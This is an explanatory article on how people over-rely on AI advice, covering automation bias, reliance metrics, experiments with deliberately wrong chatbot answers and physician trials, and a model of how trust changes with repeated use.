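# Human over-reliance on AI advice, and whether people will come to accept outputs that unsettle them today

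## What over-reliance is and how it is measured

Over-reliance on AI advice means following a computer's recommendation when it is wrong, or letting a computer make a decision that a person should have made. Researchers first found the problem in aircraft cockpits, and later in medicine, lending and criminal justice. With chatbots, it has since spread to everyday, personal and moral decisions. In an early study from 1992, Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues simulated an engine fire and gave pilots an automated checklist that advised them to shut down the engine that was not burning. Although the cockpit instruments contradicted the checklist, three quarters of the pilots shut down the good engine, compared with a quarter of pilots using a paper checklist.

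### The terms

The checklist was decision support, which is software that gives a recommendation but leaves the final decision to a person. A program that marks a suspicious spot on a breast scan is another example. Large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are programs trained on text to produce text. They also become decision support when someone asks them whether to accept a job offer.

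Reliance is the act of following a recommendation. Trust is an attitude, the belief that one can rely on the system, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. People can have either without the other. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but still concludes that following the advice is his best option. Trust and reliance are only loosely related. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's answers on a trust scale correlated with their reliance on the AI's recommendations at r = 0.425, accounting for about 18% of the variation in reliance. Experimenters therefore need to observe people's decisions to measure over-reliance.

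*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) defines over-reliance as accepting a system's output when it is incorrect, or delegating a decision when delegation is inappropriate. Its example is a doctor who wrongly accepts an AI's diagnosis without checking it against the patient's symptoms. Nearly all the measurement described below concerns incorrect output, because researchers can check an answer against a key, while whether a decision was fit to delegate is a matter of judgement. The researchers Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for an extreme form of over-reliance, in which a person adopts the AI's answer as their own with minimal scrutiny.

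Under-reliance, the opposite error, is rejecting a correct recommendation. It includes cases of algorithm aversion, where people turn down advice from an algorithm that they would have taken from a person.

### Automation bias

Mosier later studied what had happened to the pilots with the psychologist Linda Skitka. They called it automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over contrary information from other sources. It produces two kinds of mistake. An error of commission happens when a person follows a wrong prompt, as the pilots did with the checklist. An error of omission happens when the system fails to flag a problem and the person, who has stopped looking, misses it too.

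Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes an experiment that Mark Burdick of NASA helped run. Eighty student volunteers flew a basic simulator, half of them with an automated aid. The aided students had a far lower response rate than the students who had only their flight instruments.

Research on complacency, the failure to monitor a system that usually works, suggests that training may not prevent the related problem of over-reliance. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments up to that date, found complacency in both novices and experts when other tasks competed for their attention, and found that simple practice did not remove it. The review also concluded that imperfect decision aids lead to both omission and commission errors.

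Later writers have applied the idea to organisations as well as individual operators. For example, *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, looks for causes in the user, the technical design and the institution.

Errors of omission deserve more attention than they get in research on LLMs. Someone who asks a chatbot to list the risky clauses in a contract, and signs after reading the list, has relied on the chatbot for every clause it left out. The usual experiment gives participants an explicit recommendation on every question, so it can count only errors of commission.

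### The advice-taking experiment

In that experiment, the participant answers a question alone, sees the AI's advice, and then gives a final answer, which may be the same as the first. Psychologists had long used this design to study advice between people, with a "judge" who makes the decision and an "advisor" who offers an opinion. For most researchers, the goal is appropriate reliance, which means agreeing with the AI when it is right and disagreeing when it is wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives this as one common definition and adds that the literature has never defined the term well.

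Without a participant's first answer, a researcher who sees them agree with the AI cannot tell whether the advice changed their mind or matched what they already thought. Schemmer and colleagues think the difference also matters ethically. A doctor who would have missed a cancer anyway is in a different position from one who found it and then dropped the diagnosis on the software's advice.

Suppose a participant answers 100 yes-or-no questions with the help of an AI that is right on 80 of them. The counts below are invented for illustration.

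| First answer | Advice | Questions | Final answer matches the advice | Final answer goes against the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 12 (correct AI reliance) | 8 (under-reliance) |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 3 (over-reliance) | 7 (correct self-reliance) |
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Schemmer and colleagues set aside the 70 questions on which the first answer and the advice agree, because nobody can say whether the person relied on the AI there or on themselves. From the remaining 30 they compute two ratios:

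Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = wrong first answers corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met right advice

Relative self-reliance (RSR) = right first answers kept against wrong advice ÷ all right first answers that met wrong advice

Here RAIR is 12/20, or 60%, and RSR is 7/10, or 70%. A perfect judge of advice would score 100% on both. Someone who always followed the AI would have a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of zero, and someone who always ignored it would have the reverse, so both measures are needed. Over-reliance in this narrow sense is 100% minus RSR.

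In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. In the group that received advice without explanations, RAIR was 29.59% and RSR was 71.87%. This means that participants gave up a correct answer for wrong advice in about 28% of the cases where they could have, and rejected correct advice in about 70% of the cases where their own answer was wrong. The result suggests that under-reliance was the bigger problem in this experiment, but the setting favoured it. The researchers had picked the reviews so that the AI was right on exactly half of them, while participants working alone were right on 55.5%, so ignoring the advice did little harm to accuracy.

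Other researchers have applied the method to different tasks. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), lay people chose between a cold, influenza and dengue. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) used advice from an LLM on tasks that included questions from the American law-school admission test. It also added a measure, the rate of taking up right advice divided by the rate of giving in to wrong advice. For the invented participant, this is 60% divided by 30%, or 2, so she is twice as likely to change her mind when the advice is right as when it is wrong.

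Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, point out that the stepwise design differs from many real decisions, in which people see the recommendation from the start and so never give an independent first answer. Asking for a first answer may also anchor people to it. A laboratory RSR of 70% may therefore overstate the same people's RSR at work. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that 20 used the stepwise design and 20 recruited novices. In 45% of the experiments, the task was unrelated to the participants' expertise.

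### Why the rate of agreement misleads

Many experiments report a simpler measure, the share of decisions in which the person ends up agreeing with the AI. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) describes both this "agreement fraction" and the "switch fraction", the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the AI's answer. The participant in the table agrees with the AI on 85 of 100 questions and switches in 15 of 30 initial disagreements. Neither figure shows whether the advice was right.

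Even with that information, researchers can reach opposite verdicts on the same person. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists three tests for excessive reliance:

- The person accepts advice more often than the advice is right. She does: 85% against 80%.
- The person accepts wrong advice more often than right advice. She does not: she ends up with the AI's answer on 13 of the 20 questions where it is wrong, or 65%, and on 72 of the 80 where it is right, or 90%.
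- The person gives up right answers for wrong advice more often than wrong answers for right advice. Again she does not, at 30% against 60%.

She and the AI were both wrong from the start on ten questions. Of the 22 experiments Raees and Papangelis examined, ten used what they call the traditional view, which counts such cases as over-reliance, and another ten followed Schemmer and colleagues in excluding them. She over-relied 13 times by the traditional count and three times by the other. Any figure for how often people "follow wrong AI advice" depends on this choice, so two figures are comparable only if the researchers chose the same way.

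### When following is rational

Whether over-reliance does harm depends on what the person would have achieved by overriding. Let the AI be right with probability p. The person overrides a share f of its right answers, and is then wrong. She also overrides a share r of its wrong answers, and in a share c of those overrides she finds the right answer herself. Her accuracy is then

p(1 − f) + (1 − p)rc

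The first term represents the right answers she accepts, and the second represents the wrong ones she corrects. Schoeffer and colleagues consider the case with two options, where rejecting the wrong answer leaves only the right one, so c equals 1. With LLMs, c can be less than 1, because a person may recognize a bad answer and replace it with another bad one.

If p = 0.8, f = 0.1, r = 0.5 and c = 0.8, the first term is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and the second is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.08. They add up to 0.80, which is what the AI scores alone. The person caught half of the AI's errors, which is respectable given that participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) overrode wrong advice in roughly 38 to 40% of trials. But she also rejected enough right answers to cancel the gain, so she would have scored the same, and finished sooner, by accepting everything without reading it.

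She is more accurate than the AI only if (1 − p)rc is larger than pf, or equivalently if rc/f exceeds p/(1 − p). At p = 0.8 the threshold is 4, so she must be more than four times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. At p = 0.95 the threshold is 19, and the same person with the same habits would score 87.5%, well below the AI's 95%. The case for simply following the AI therefore gets stronger as the AI gets more accurate. Someone who can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones does best by always following it, as long as it beats chance. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that a person who follows 70% of the recommendations of a 70%-accurate AI, choosing blindly which to follow, will be right 58% of the time.

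In an experiment by Liu and colleagues, which Schoeffer and colleagues re-analysed, participants over-relied on an AI but would have scored higher by relying on it more. The AI was right about 67.4% of the time. In one condition, participants followed 85.9% of its recommendations, and in 28.5% of all decisions they followed a wrong one, which is over-reliance by almost any definition. But they also rejected right advice more often than wrong advice, in 10.0% of decisions compared with 4.1%, so their accuracy was 61.5%, below the AI's. They lacked the ability to pick out the bad advice, and a general warning to trust the AI less would not have given it to them.

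The formula also explains why nobody can read over-reliance off the rate of agreement. In the example the person agrees with the AI 82% of the time. Other people could agree just as often, with p = 0.8 and c = 0.8 throughout, and get very different results:

| | Share of right answers overridden (f) | Share of wrong answers overridden (r) | Wrong answers followed per 100 decisions | Agreement with the AI | Accuracy |
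|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides only wrong answers | 0 | 0.90 | 2 | 82% | 94.4% |
| The example | 0.10 | 0.50 | 10 | 82% | 80.0% |
| Overrides at random | 0.18 | 0.18 | 16.4 | 82% | 68.5% |

*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) shows that if an AI is right two thirds of the time and people follow it two thirds of the time, their accuracy can lie anywhere between 33.3% and 100%. Luck also affects accuracy in small samples. Schoeffer and colleagues find that over ten decisions with a 70%-accurate AI, a person who follows only seven recommendations, chosen blindly, will beat the AI 18.3% of the time.

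The argument for following AI advice has limits. It requires a value for p, but people who ask a chatbot a question seldom know how often it is right on questions of that kind. It also assumes that people can't tell wrong answers from right ones. Schemmer and colleagues observe that when errors have a recognisable pattern, people can learn to spot them and do better than either the person or the AI alone. Finally, the argument relies on accuracy, which counts a missed tumour and an unnecessary second scan as equal mistakes.

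### Wrong advice and disturbing output

All of these measures require a known correct answer. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers developed them mostly on classification tasks, which have fixed answers, and that the output of generative AI often has no such answer to compare it with. Personal and moral advice is the hardest case because it may have no single objectively correct answer, as *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes. If someone asks an LLM whether to report a colleague and then follows its recommendation, a researcher can record that the advice moved them, but nobody can say which row of the table the case belongs in.

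Two questions about the future of AI advice therefore need separate evidence. The first is whether people follow wrong advice, which the three-step experiment can test wherever a right answer exists. The second is whether people will stop objecting to kinds of output that disturb them now, such as a chatbot passing moral judgement on its user or talking as if it had feelings. People can be disturbed by output that isn't wrong, or be at ease with a wrong answer. Researchers have to ask people about their objections more than once, over time, to find out whether those objections are fading. Observing what people do with the advice isn't enough, because they may accept it while keeping their reservations about the system that gave it, as *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* reports from earlier work.

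## Why people accept a wrong recommendation

A person using an AI has several chances to avoid accepting a wrong answer. They can decide not to ask. If they do ask, they may already believe something else, notice that the answer looks odd, or check it. They can also decline to give an answer themselves. Psychologists have tested most of these steps with chatbots, mainly using short questions with known answers.

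### The puzzle experiments

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) starts from the theory that people think in two ways. System 1 is fast and intuitive, and System 2 is slow and deliberate. People usually give the intuitive answer unless something makes them doubt it and deliberate.

Shaw and Nave add a System 3, reasoning that happens in software rather than in the brain. They use the term cognitive offloading for cases where a person uses System 3 and keeps thinking, as when someone does a sum on a calculator and then considers whether the total is plausible. In cognitive surrender, the person never starts to deliberate. Shaw and Nave explain this by saying that people treat a fluent, confident answer as authoritative, so they don't feel the doubt that would normally make them deliberate.

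To test this, they used seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with an intuitive answer that is wrong. In the best-known puzzle from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball seems to cost ten cents, but it costs five.

In Study 1, 359 people solved the puzzles in a university laboratory. A random 121 worked alone, and the other 238 had a ChatGPT assistant (GPT-4o) on the screen that they could use or ignore. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made the assistant give either the right answer or the intuitive wrong one, chosen at random and always with a short explanation. If a participant asked about anything else, the assistant behaved normally.

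People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with the assistant solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. The figures for people with the assistant include puzzles where they never opened the chat.

### Whether to ask

Participants opened the chat on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed right answers 92.7% of the time and wrong answers 79.8% of the time. The second figure is widely quoted, often without mention that it covers only the puzzles on which participants opened the chat. For example, The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes people accepting incorrect AI answers 80% of the time. But of every 100 puzzles on which the assistant was set to be wrong, participants consulted it on about 53 and followed it on about 42.

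Participants who scored higher on a questionnaire about trust in AI opened the chat more often, while those who scored higher on "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, opened it less often. The 79.8% figure therefore describes people who had already shown some willingness to rely on the assistant, and the others might not have followed it as readily.

### What the person would have answered anyway

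Many people reach the intuitive wrong answer by themselves. Participants working alone got 54.2% of the puzzles wrong, and Shaw explains in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on "Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial"* (2026) that people taking this test generally give either the intuitive answer or the correct one. A participant who asked the assistant, read "ten cents" and typed "ten cents" may have believed it already. Shaw and Nave did not ask participants for a first answer, which would have shown whether they did.

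Their group averages allow an estimate of how many of these errors the assistant caused. When the assistant was set to give wrong answers, accuracy was 14.3 percentage points lower than for people working alone. If the assistant made a difference only on the 52.8% of puzzles where people opened the chat, accuracy on those puzzles fell by 14.3 ÷ 0.528, or about 27 points. People gave the wrong assistant's answer about 80 of every 100 times they consulted it, and by this estimate they would have been wrong without it in about 53 of those 80 cases.

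In the other 27 cases, they would have been right without the advice. They overrode the assistant about 20 times, so on their own they would have been right at most 47 times in 100. Wrong advice therefore led them to miss at least 57% of the answers they would otherwise have got right. That is much lower than 79.8%, but still twice the comparable figure of 28% that Schemmer and colleagues found with hotel reviews.

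Shaw and Nave's classification of responses has the same problem. Of the cases across their three studies in which someone consulted a wrong assistant, they count 73.2% as surrender, because the person gave the assistant's answer, and 19.7% as offloading, because the person overrode it and was right. Both labels describe how the person was thinking, but Shaw and Nave infer them from the final answer alone. Someone who worked through the puzzle carefully, made the usual mistake and then saw the assistant agree would count as having surrendered.

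### Presentation and checking

According to the theory, fluent, confident wording plays a large part in surrender. The experiments don't test this, because the assistant sounded confident whether it was right or wrong, and no group saw a hesitant version. Seeing more of an AI's reasoning may not help people catch its errors. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that physicians who had received a biased diagnosis from an LLM did no better after reading its reasoning, although the estimates are too imprecise to show the size of any effect.

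In Study 2, Shaw and Nave recruited 485 people, partly online, and gave 228 of them only 30 seconds per puzzle to limit their time for checking. Running out of time counted as a wrong answer. Everyone could use the assistant on all but one puzzle, which served as the comparison. The table separates the 315 people who used the assistant at least twice from the 170 who used it once or never.

| Puzzles solved in Study 2 | No time limit | 30 seconds |
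|---|---|---|
| Puzzle without the assistant, everyone | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| People who used the assistant once or never | 51.5% | 34.0% |
| Regular users, assistant right | 80.0% | 71.3% |
| Regular users, assistant wrong | 20.4% | 12.1% |

Time pressure lowered accuracy in every row. Regular users who were shown a correct answer lost about 9 points, compared with 14 on the puzzle without the assistant. Even with 30 seconds, they did far better than people with unlimited time and no AI.

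The time limit did not make people follow the assistant more, which suggests that a lack of time to deliberate is not why they accept wrong answers. People followed wrong answers 74.6% of the time without a limit and 72.3% with one, and they opened the chat slightly less often under the limit. The rate for right answers fell from 80.3% to 67.4%, perhaps because some people ran out of time before typing the answer. The limit did make people less likely to correct the assistant's mistakes. When people under time pressure consulted a wrong assistant, they ended up with the right answer 6.2% of the time, compared with 19.7% across all three studies. Most of the people who followed wrong advice without a time limit probably didn't use the extra time to check it.

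Trust predicted who followed the assistant in both studies. In Study 1, a participant whose trust was one standard deviation above average had about 3.5 times the average participant's odds of following a wrong answer. But participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles, so using the assistant may also have affected their trust.

The evidence on fluid intelligence, which Shaw and Nave measured with a two-minute reasoning test, is more mixed. In Study 1, people who scored one standard deviation higher had about three quarters lower odds of following a wrong answer. In Study 2, scores did not predict whether people followed the advice, but that analysis combined right and wrong advice, and following right advice is not a sign of poor reasoning. When Shaw and Nave pooled all three studies, people with higher scores were again less likely to follow wrong answers.

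These puzzles are easier to check than most things people ask a chatbot. Anyone can add $1.10 and ten cents and see that the total is too high. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify independently. This suggests that people asking about a legal clause or a drug interaction would check less than the participants in these experiments did.

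### Confidence

In Study 1, access to the assistant raised confidence by about 12 percentage points and accuracy by about 5. At the end of the study, participants with the assistant rated their confidence in their answers at 77.0% on average, compared with 65.3% for people working alone. They had solved about 51% of the puzzles, averaging the results for right and wrong advice, while people working alone had solved 45.8%. Participants who happened to get more wrong advice were not significantly less confident than those who got less.

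Shaw and Nave asked for only one overall confidence rating in Studies 1 and 2, so these figures don't show how sure anyone was of a particular wrong answer. In their third study they asked after every puzzle, and people were about as confident when the advice was wrong as when it was right.

### Whether following was reasonable

Shaw and Nave write that surrender is "not inherently irrational". In the call with The Capitol Forum, Nave said that when the AI is right, as it often is, "it makes sense to surrender to it".

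Following the advice arguably made sense in these experiments too. Participants probably knew ChatGPT as a capable program. Nobody told them that this version was rigged or, in the first two studies, when they had made a mistake. The accuracy formula in the previous section implies that people who can't tell an adviser's right answers from its wrong ones do best to follow any adviser more accurate than they are. People who solve 46% of the puzzles alone would need a very low opinion of ChatGPT to think they were more accurate.

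People who had the assistant scored about 5 points higher on average than people who didn't, even though it was wrong about half the time. The gains in Study 2 were similar, at 5 points without a time limit and 6 with one. The assistant's wrong answers did limited damage because people would often have given the same answers without it.

The main argument on the other side, which Shaw stresses in the same call, is that participants could have told right answers from wrong ones with a little checking. But people working alone had the same opportunity to check their intuitive answers, and they still got more than half of the puzzles wrong. Checking is easy for someone who thinks to do it, and the test in large part measures whether people think to do it.

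Checking also takes effort, and only the third study paid people for right answers. Suppose a participant believes that ChatGPT solves 95% of such puzzles and that she would catch half of its errors by checking. She would expect checking to correct 2.5 answers in every 100. Over seven puzzles, that is about one extra right answer for every six people who check. Someone with nothing to gain from a right answer could reasonably decide not to check. If she made a mistake, it was believing the 95% figure, and she had no evidence that this assistant was worse than usual.

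Shaw and Nave randomised both access to the assistant and its accuracy, so they can show that wrong advice made people do worse than they would have done alone. It remains unclear from their experiment whether people followed the advice because they had stopped thinking or because they had a sensible estimate of how often ChatGPT is right. Telling some participants that the assistant was unreliable would help to separate these explanations. Researchers would also need to give another group the same answers from a human adviser to tell whether people defer to AI more than they would to any confident source.

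### Questions chosen so that the AI would fail

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tried to rule out sensible trust as a reason for following advice by using advice that was almost always wrong. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, they asked six questions about visual details in films, such as Agatha's hairstyle in *The Grand Budapest Hotel* and the vehicle Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. They chose details that people seldom write about online, because a model trained on text is likely to invent them. The advice came from a model called Step 3.5 Flash. Stronger models, including GPT-5.5, all failed on Monica's vehicle but often answered the other questions correctly. The experiments therefore measure how people respond to wrong advice, but not how often AI gives it.

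Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers counted a blank or random typing as declining, along with "I don't know". In the first four experiments in the table, people with AI could choose whether to ask it. In Study 4, its answer appeared beside every question. These are the results when no money depended on the answers:

| Experiment | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
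|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1a | 35.7% | 6.4% | – | – |
| Study 1b | 43.6% | 2.6% | – | – |
| Study 2 | 17.3% | 1.4% | 27.6% | 10.0% |
| Study 3 | 31.7% | 1.7% | 27.8% | 10.5% |
| Study 4 | 34.5% | 1.2% | 27.1% | 7.2% |

Press reports such as The Next Web's combine three results: "I don't know" answers fell from 44% to 3%, accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, and confidence rose from 30% to 76%. No single group of participants produced all three. The first comes from Study 1b, the second combines Studies 2 to 4, and the third comes from Study 2, the only one that asked about confidence. In Study 2, people declined to answer only 17% of the time even without AI. Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that having to rate their confidence encouraged participants to guess.

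These experiments avoid two of the problems with the puzzles. Few people would think of a boar on the bow of the pirate ship in *Asterix* unprompted, so participants would not have reached the AI's wrong answers alone. Accuracy fell by about two thirds, meaning people gave up many answers they would otherwise have got right. In Study 4, everyone in the AI group saw the advice, so the result doesn't depend on who chose to ask.

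Participants in Study 4 scored 7.2%, and someone who copied every answer they were shown would have scored between 6% and 11%. For each question, the researchers showed one of three stored answers, chosen at random. One of the 18 stored answers, that the turtle in *Momo* is green, was on their list of acceptable answers. The estimate is a range because another, a white football uniform with blue trim, may have been accepted as "white".

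They also asked for advice far more often than people solving puzzles did. In Study 2 they consulted the AI on an average of 5.4 of the six questions, or about 90%. Unlike the price of a ball in a puzzle, the colour of a cartoon turtle can't be worked out by reasoning, so people who didn't ask the AI had to remember, guess or decline to answer.

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that an available answer lowers the threshold at which people think they know enough to respond. Their data fit a simpler explanation equally well, that the advice makes people more confident and the threshold stays the same. In half of the groups in Studies 2 to 4, a right answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one cost 10 cents and declining cost nothing, so answering was worthwhile for anyone more than 50% sure. In Study 2, people in these groups who had AI were 73.5% confident on average, so it made sense for them to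 answer, but they got only 17.3% of the questions right. Under the payment rule, they would have lost about 38 cents each over the six questions, compared with about 7 cents for people without AI.

Having money at stake made people more careful. In Study 2, they asked for advice on 4.9 questions instead of 5.4, and their accuracy rose from 10.0% to 17.3%. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of payment on people's willingness to decline, but found no sign of this in any of the three studies that tested it. Even with money at stake, people with AI declined at most 8% of the time, compared with 21% to 41% for people without it.

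Participants may have had good reason to trust the AI, although Marcoccia and colleagues argue that they can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool because it was nearly always wrong. The participants didn't know that it was unreliable, and the questions gave them little chance to find out. Whether it is sensible to trust a source depends on what a person has reason to believe about it, and years of mostly correct answers about films would be a reason to believe the next one. In the groups without payment, a wrong guess also had no worse consequences than declining to answer. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested an AI that is usually right, and if people stopped saying "I don't know" after consulting one, most observers would say they had learned something.

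The experiments do show that people did not notice when the advice stopped deserving their trust. People working alone could have given the right answer about a quarter of the time, but most of them dropped it when the AI offered another. In older research on advice between people, which Marcoccia and colleagues cite, the usual error is to give advice too little weight. People typically move only about a third of the way towards an adviser's opinion, even when moving halfway would make them more accurate.

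### Physicians with faulty advice

Professionals have more relevant knowledge than someone trying to remember a film, and more reason to care about the answer. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on LLMs, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside the usual reference sources. Half received the recommendations unaltered, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the recommendations.

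Three graders scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. Scores averaged 84.9% in the group with unaltered advice and 73.3% in the group with planted errors. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. If the second figure covers all six cases, and the second group did as well as the first on the three with sound recommendations, its accuracy on the three with faulty recommendations would have been nearly 30 points lower than the first group's.

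Both groups had AI, so the trial can't show whether the faulty advice left physicians worse off than no advice. Other work suggests that faulty advice can have this effect. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study in which 223 health professionals were significantly less accurate with incorrect AI recommendations than they were unaided.

Experience gives people some protection against wrong recommendations. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to give the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced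 radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The very experienced radiologists presumably did better because they had firmer opinions of their own to weigh against the suggestions.

Physicians can do as badly by trusting an LLM too little as by trusting it too much. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases, half of them with access to an LLM. Those with access had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without, a difference that was not statistically significant. The LLM alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without access. The physicians with access would probably have done better by deferring to it more. In Qazi and colleagues' trial, however, deferring to the LLM would have meant accepting the planted errors in three of the six cases.

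## How reliance changes with repeated use

People who use a chatbot for months have time to learn how often it is right, which participants in an hour-long experiment mostly don't. But they also need to find out when it is wrong. Otherwise, they may stop checking its answers because they think it is more accurate than it is. Users who do discover its mistakes may stop using it, even if it is more accurate than they are.

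### A model of how trust changes

Psychologists model many kinds of learning with a simple rule, which also gives a rough picture of how experience changes trust:

new trust = old trust + learning rate × (outcome − old trust)

Trust here is a number between 0 and 1, the person's estimate of the chance that the AI's next answer will be right. The outcome is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The learning rate, also between 0 and 1, sets how far each outcome moves the estimate. With a learning rate of 0.2, trust of 0.5 rises to 0.6 after a right answer and falls to 0.4 after a wrong one.

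The table shows two people answering the same ten questions. The AI gets the fourth and ninth wrong. One person learns the correct answer every time, while the other never does and assumes the AI was right.

| Question | AI's answer | Trust if she learns of every mistake | Trust if she learns of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | Right | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | Right | 0.68 | 0.68 |
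| 3 | Right | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 4 | Wrong | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 5 | Right | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| 6 | Right | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| 7 | Right | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| 8 | Right | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| 9 | Wrong | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| 10 | Right | 0.73 | 0.95 |

With more questions, the trust of the person who sees the mistakes would fluctuate around 0.8, the AI's real accuracy, while the other person's trust would approach 1. Most users probably fall in between. Someone who notices a quarter of an 80%-accurate AI's mistakes and assumes its other answers are correct would think it was right 95% of the time. A more careful person might draw no conclusion from answers she couldn't verify, and her trust would then stay where it started.

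When errors are rare, people can overestimate an AI even if they notice every error. Someone using an AI that is right 99% of the time has a 61% chance of seeing no mistakes in the first 50 questions. After 20 right answers in a row, her trust would be 0.994, which is higher than the AI's actual accuracy of 0.99.

The model also predicts that a mistake lowers trust more when trust is high. When trust is at 0.95, another right answer adds only 0.01, while a wrong one subtracts 0.19, and the person then needs seven right answers in a row to get back to 0.95. Recent mistakes also affect current trust more than old ones. If the AI makes one mistake in ten questions, trust ends at 0.92 when the mistake comes first and at 0.75 when it comes last.

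So far the model treats the discovery of mistakes as a matter of luck, but people discover more of them when they check, and they check less when they trust the system. Suppose a person checks each answer with probability 1 − T, where T is her current trust. She catches every mistake she checks for and counts unchecked answers as right. If the AI's accuracy is p, she finds a mistake with probability (1 − p)(1 − T), and her trust changes on average by

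learning rate × p × (1 − T)

This is positive until trust reaches 1. She would eventually trust any AI completely, even one that was right only one time in ten, although that would take longer. This happens because she counts unchecked answers as successes. If she based her trust only on the answers she had checked, it would approach the AI's real accuracy.

Real trust is more complicated than this model, but some of the evidence is consistent with it. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (de Jong, 2026) describes experiments by Kahr and colleagues in which people made a series of legal decisions with AI advice. Their trust depended on how accurate the AI was, when its errors came and what kind of explanation it gave. Kahr and colleagues also did a field study of logistics professionals, who came to trust an AI planning system over time while recognising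 its imperfections. Their trust depended on the system's performance, transparency and consistency, and on their own values. The model leaves out the effect of explanations and some of the field study's findings.

### Why people abandon some systems and stop checking others

In experiments on algorithm aversion, people who have seen an algorithm make mistakes often turn to their own judgement or another person's, even when the algorithm is more accurate. Research on complacency finds nearly the opposite, that people stop monitoring a system that usually works. The model can produce both results, depending on what people find out.

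If the person in the table who learns of every mistake thinks she would be right 70% of the time on her own, she follows the AI as long as her trust in it is above 0.7. Her trust is 0.74 after the third question, so she follows the AI on the fourth. The AI gets that question wrong, her trust falls to 0.60, and she goes back to her own judgement, even though the AI is right 80% of the time. Her trust recovers in the table because she keeps seeing the AI's answers. If she stopped using it, she would get no more evidence about it, and her trust would stay at 0.60.

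This counts as algorithm aversion only if she would be more forgiving of a human adviser who made the same mistake. The model can reproduce this if she has a higher learning rate for a machine's errors than for a person's. She might think that a person who made a mistake was having a bad day, but that a program will make the same mistake every time.

Complacency develops only when mistakes are rare or hard to see. If a system is wrong once in 100 cases, an operator has to check 100 cases on average to find one mistake, which leaves her less time for other work. This may be why complacency appears when people have several tasks at once. The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment saw ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one, enough to raise trust from 0.5 to 0.95 in the model.

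The two cases therefore differ mainly in feedback. A driver whose navigation software sends her down a closed road finds out within minutes. Someone who asks a chatbot to translate a letter into a language she can't read may never find out that it got a sentence wrong. People mostly ask chatbots questions they can't answer themselves, and often nothing that happens later reveals the right answer. Complacency thus seems the greater danger with chatbots, except in subjects the user knows well.

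People can also react in both ways to the same system. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, studied software that marks possible polyps on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. When it marks something harmless, the doctor can usually see that straight away. Pedersen and colleagues note that false alarms can be exhausting and that some doctors found the alert sound especially disturbing. When both the software and the doctor miss a polyp, neither the doctor nor the patient finds out that day. A doctor could reasonably become sceptical of the software's alerts while trusting it too much when it marks nothing.

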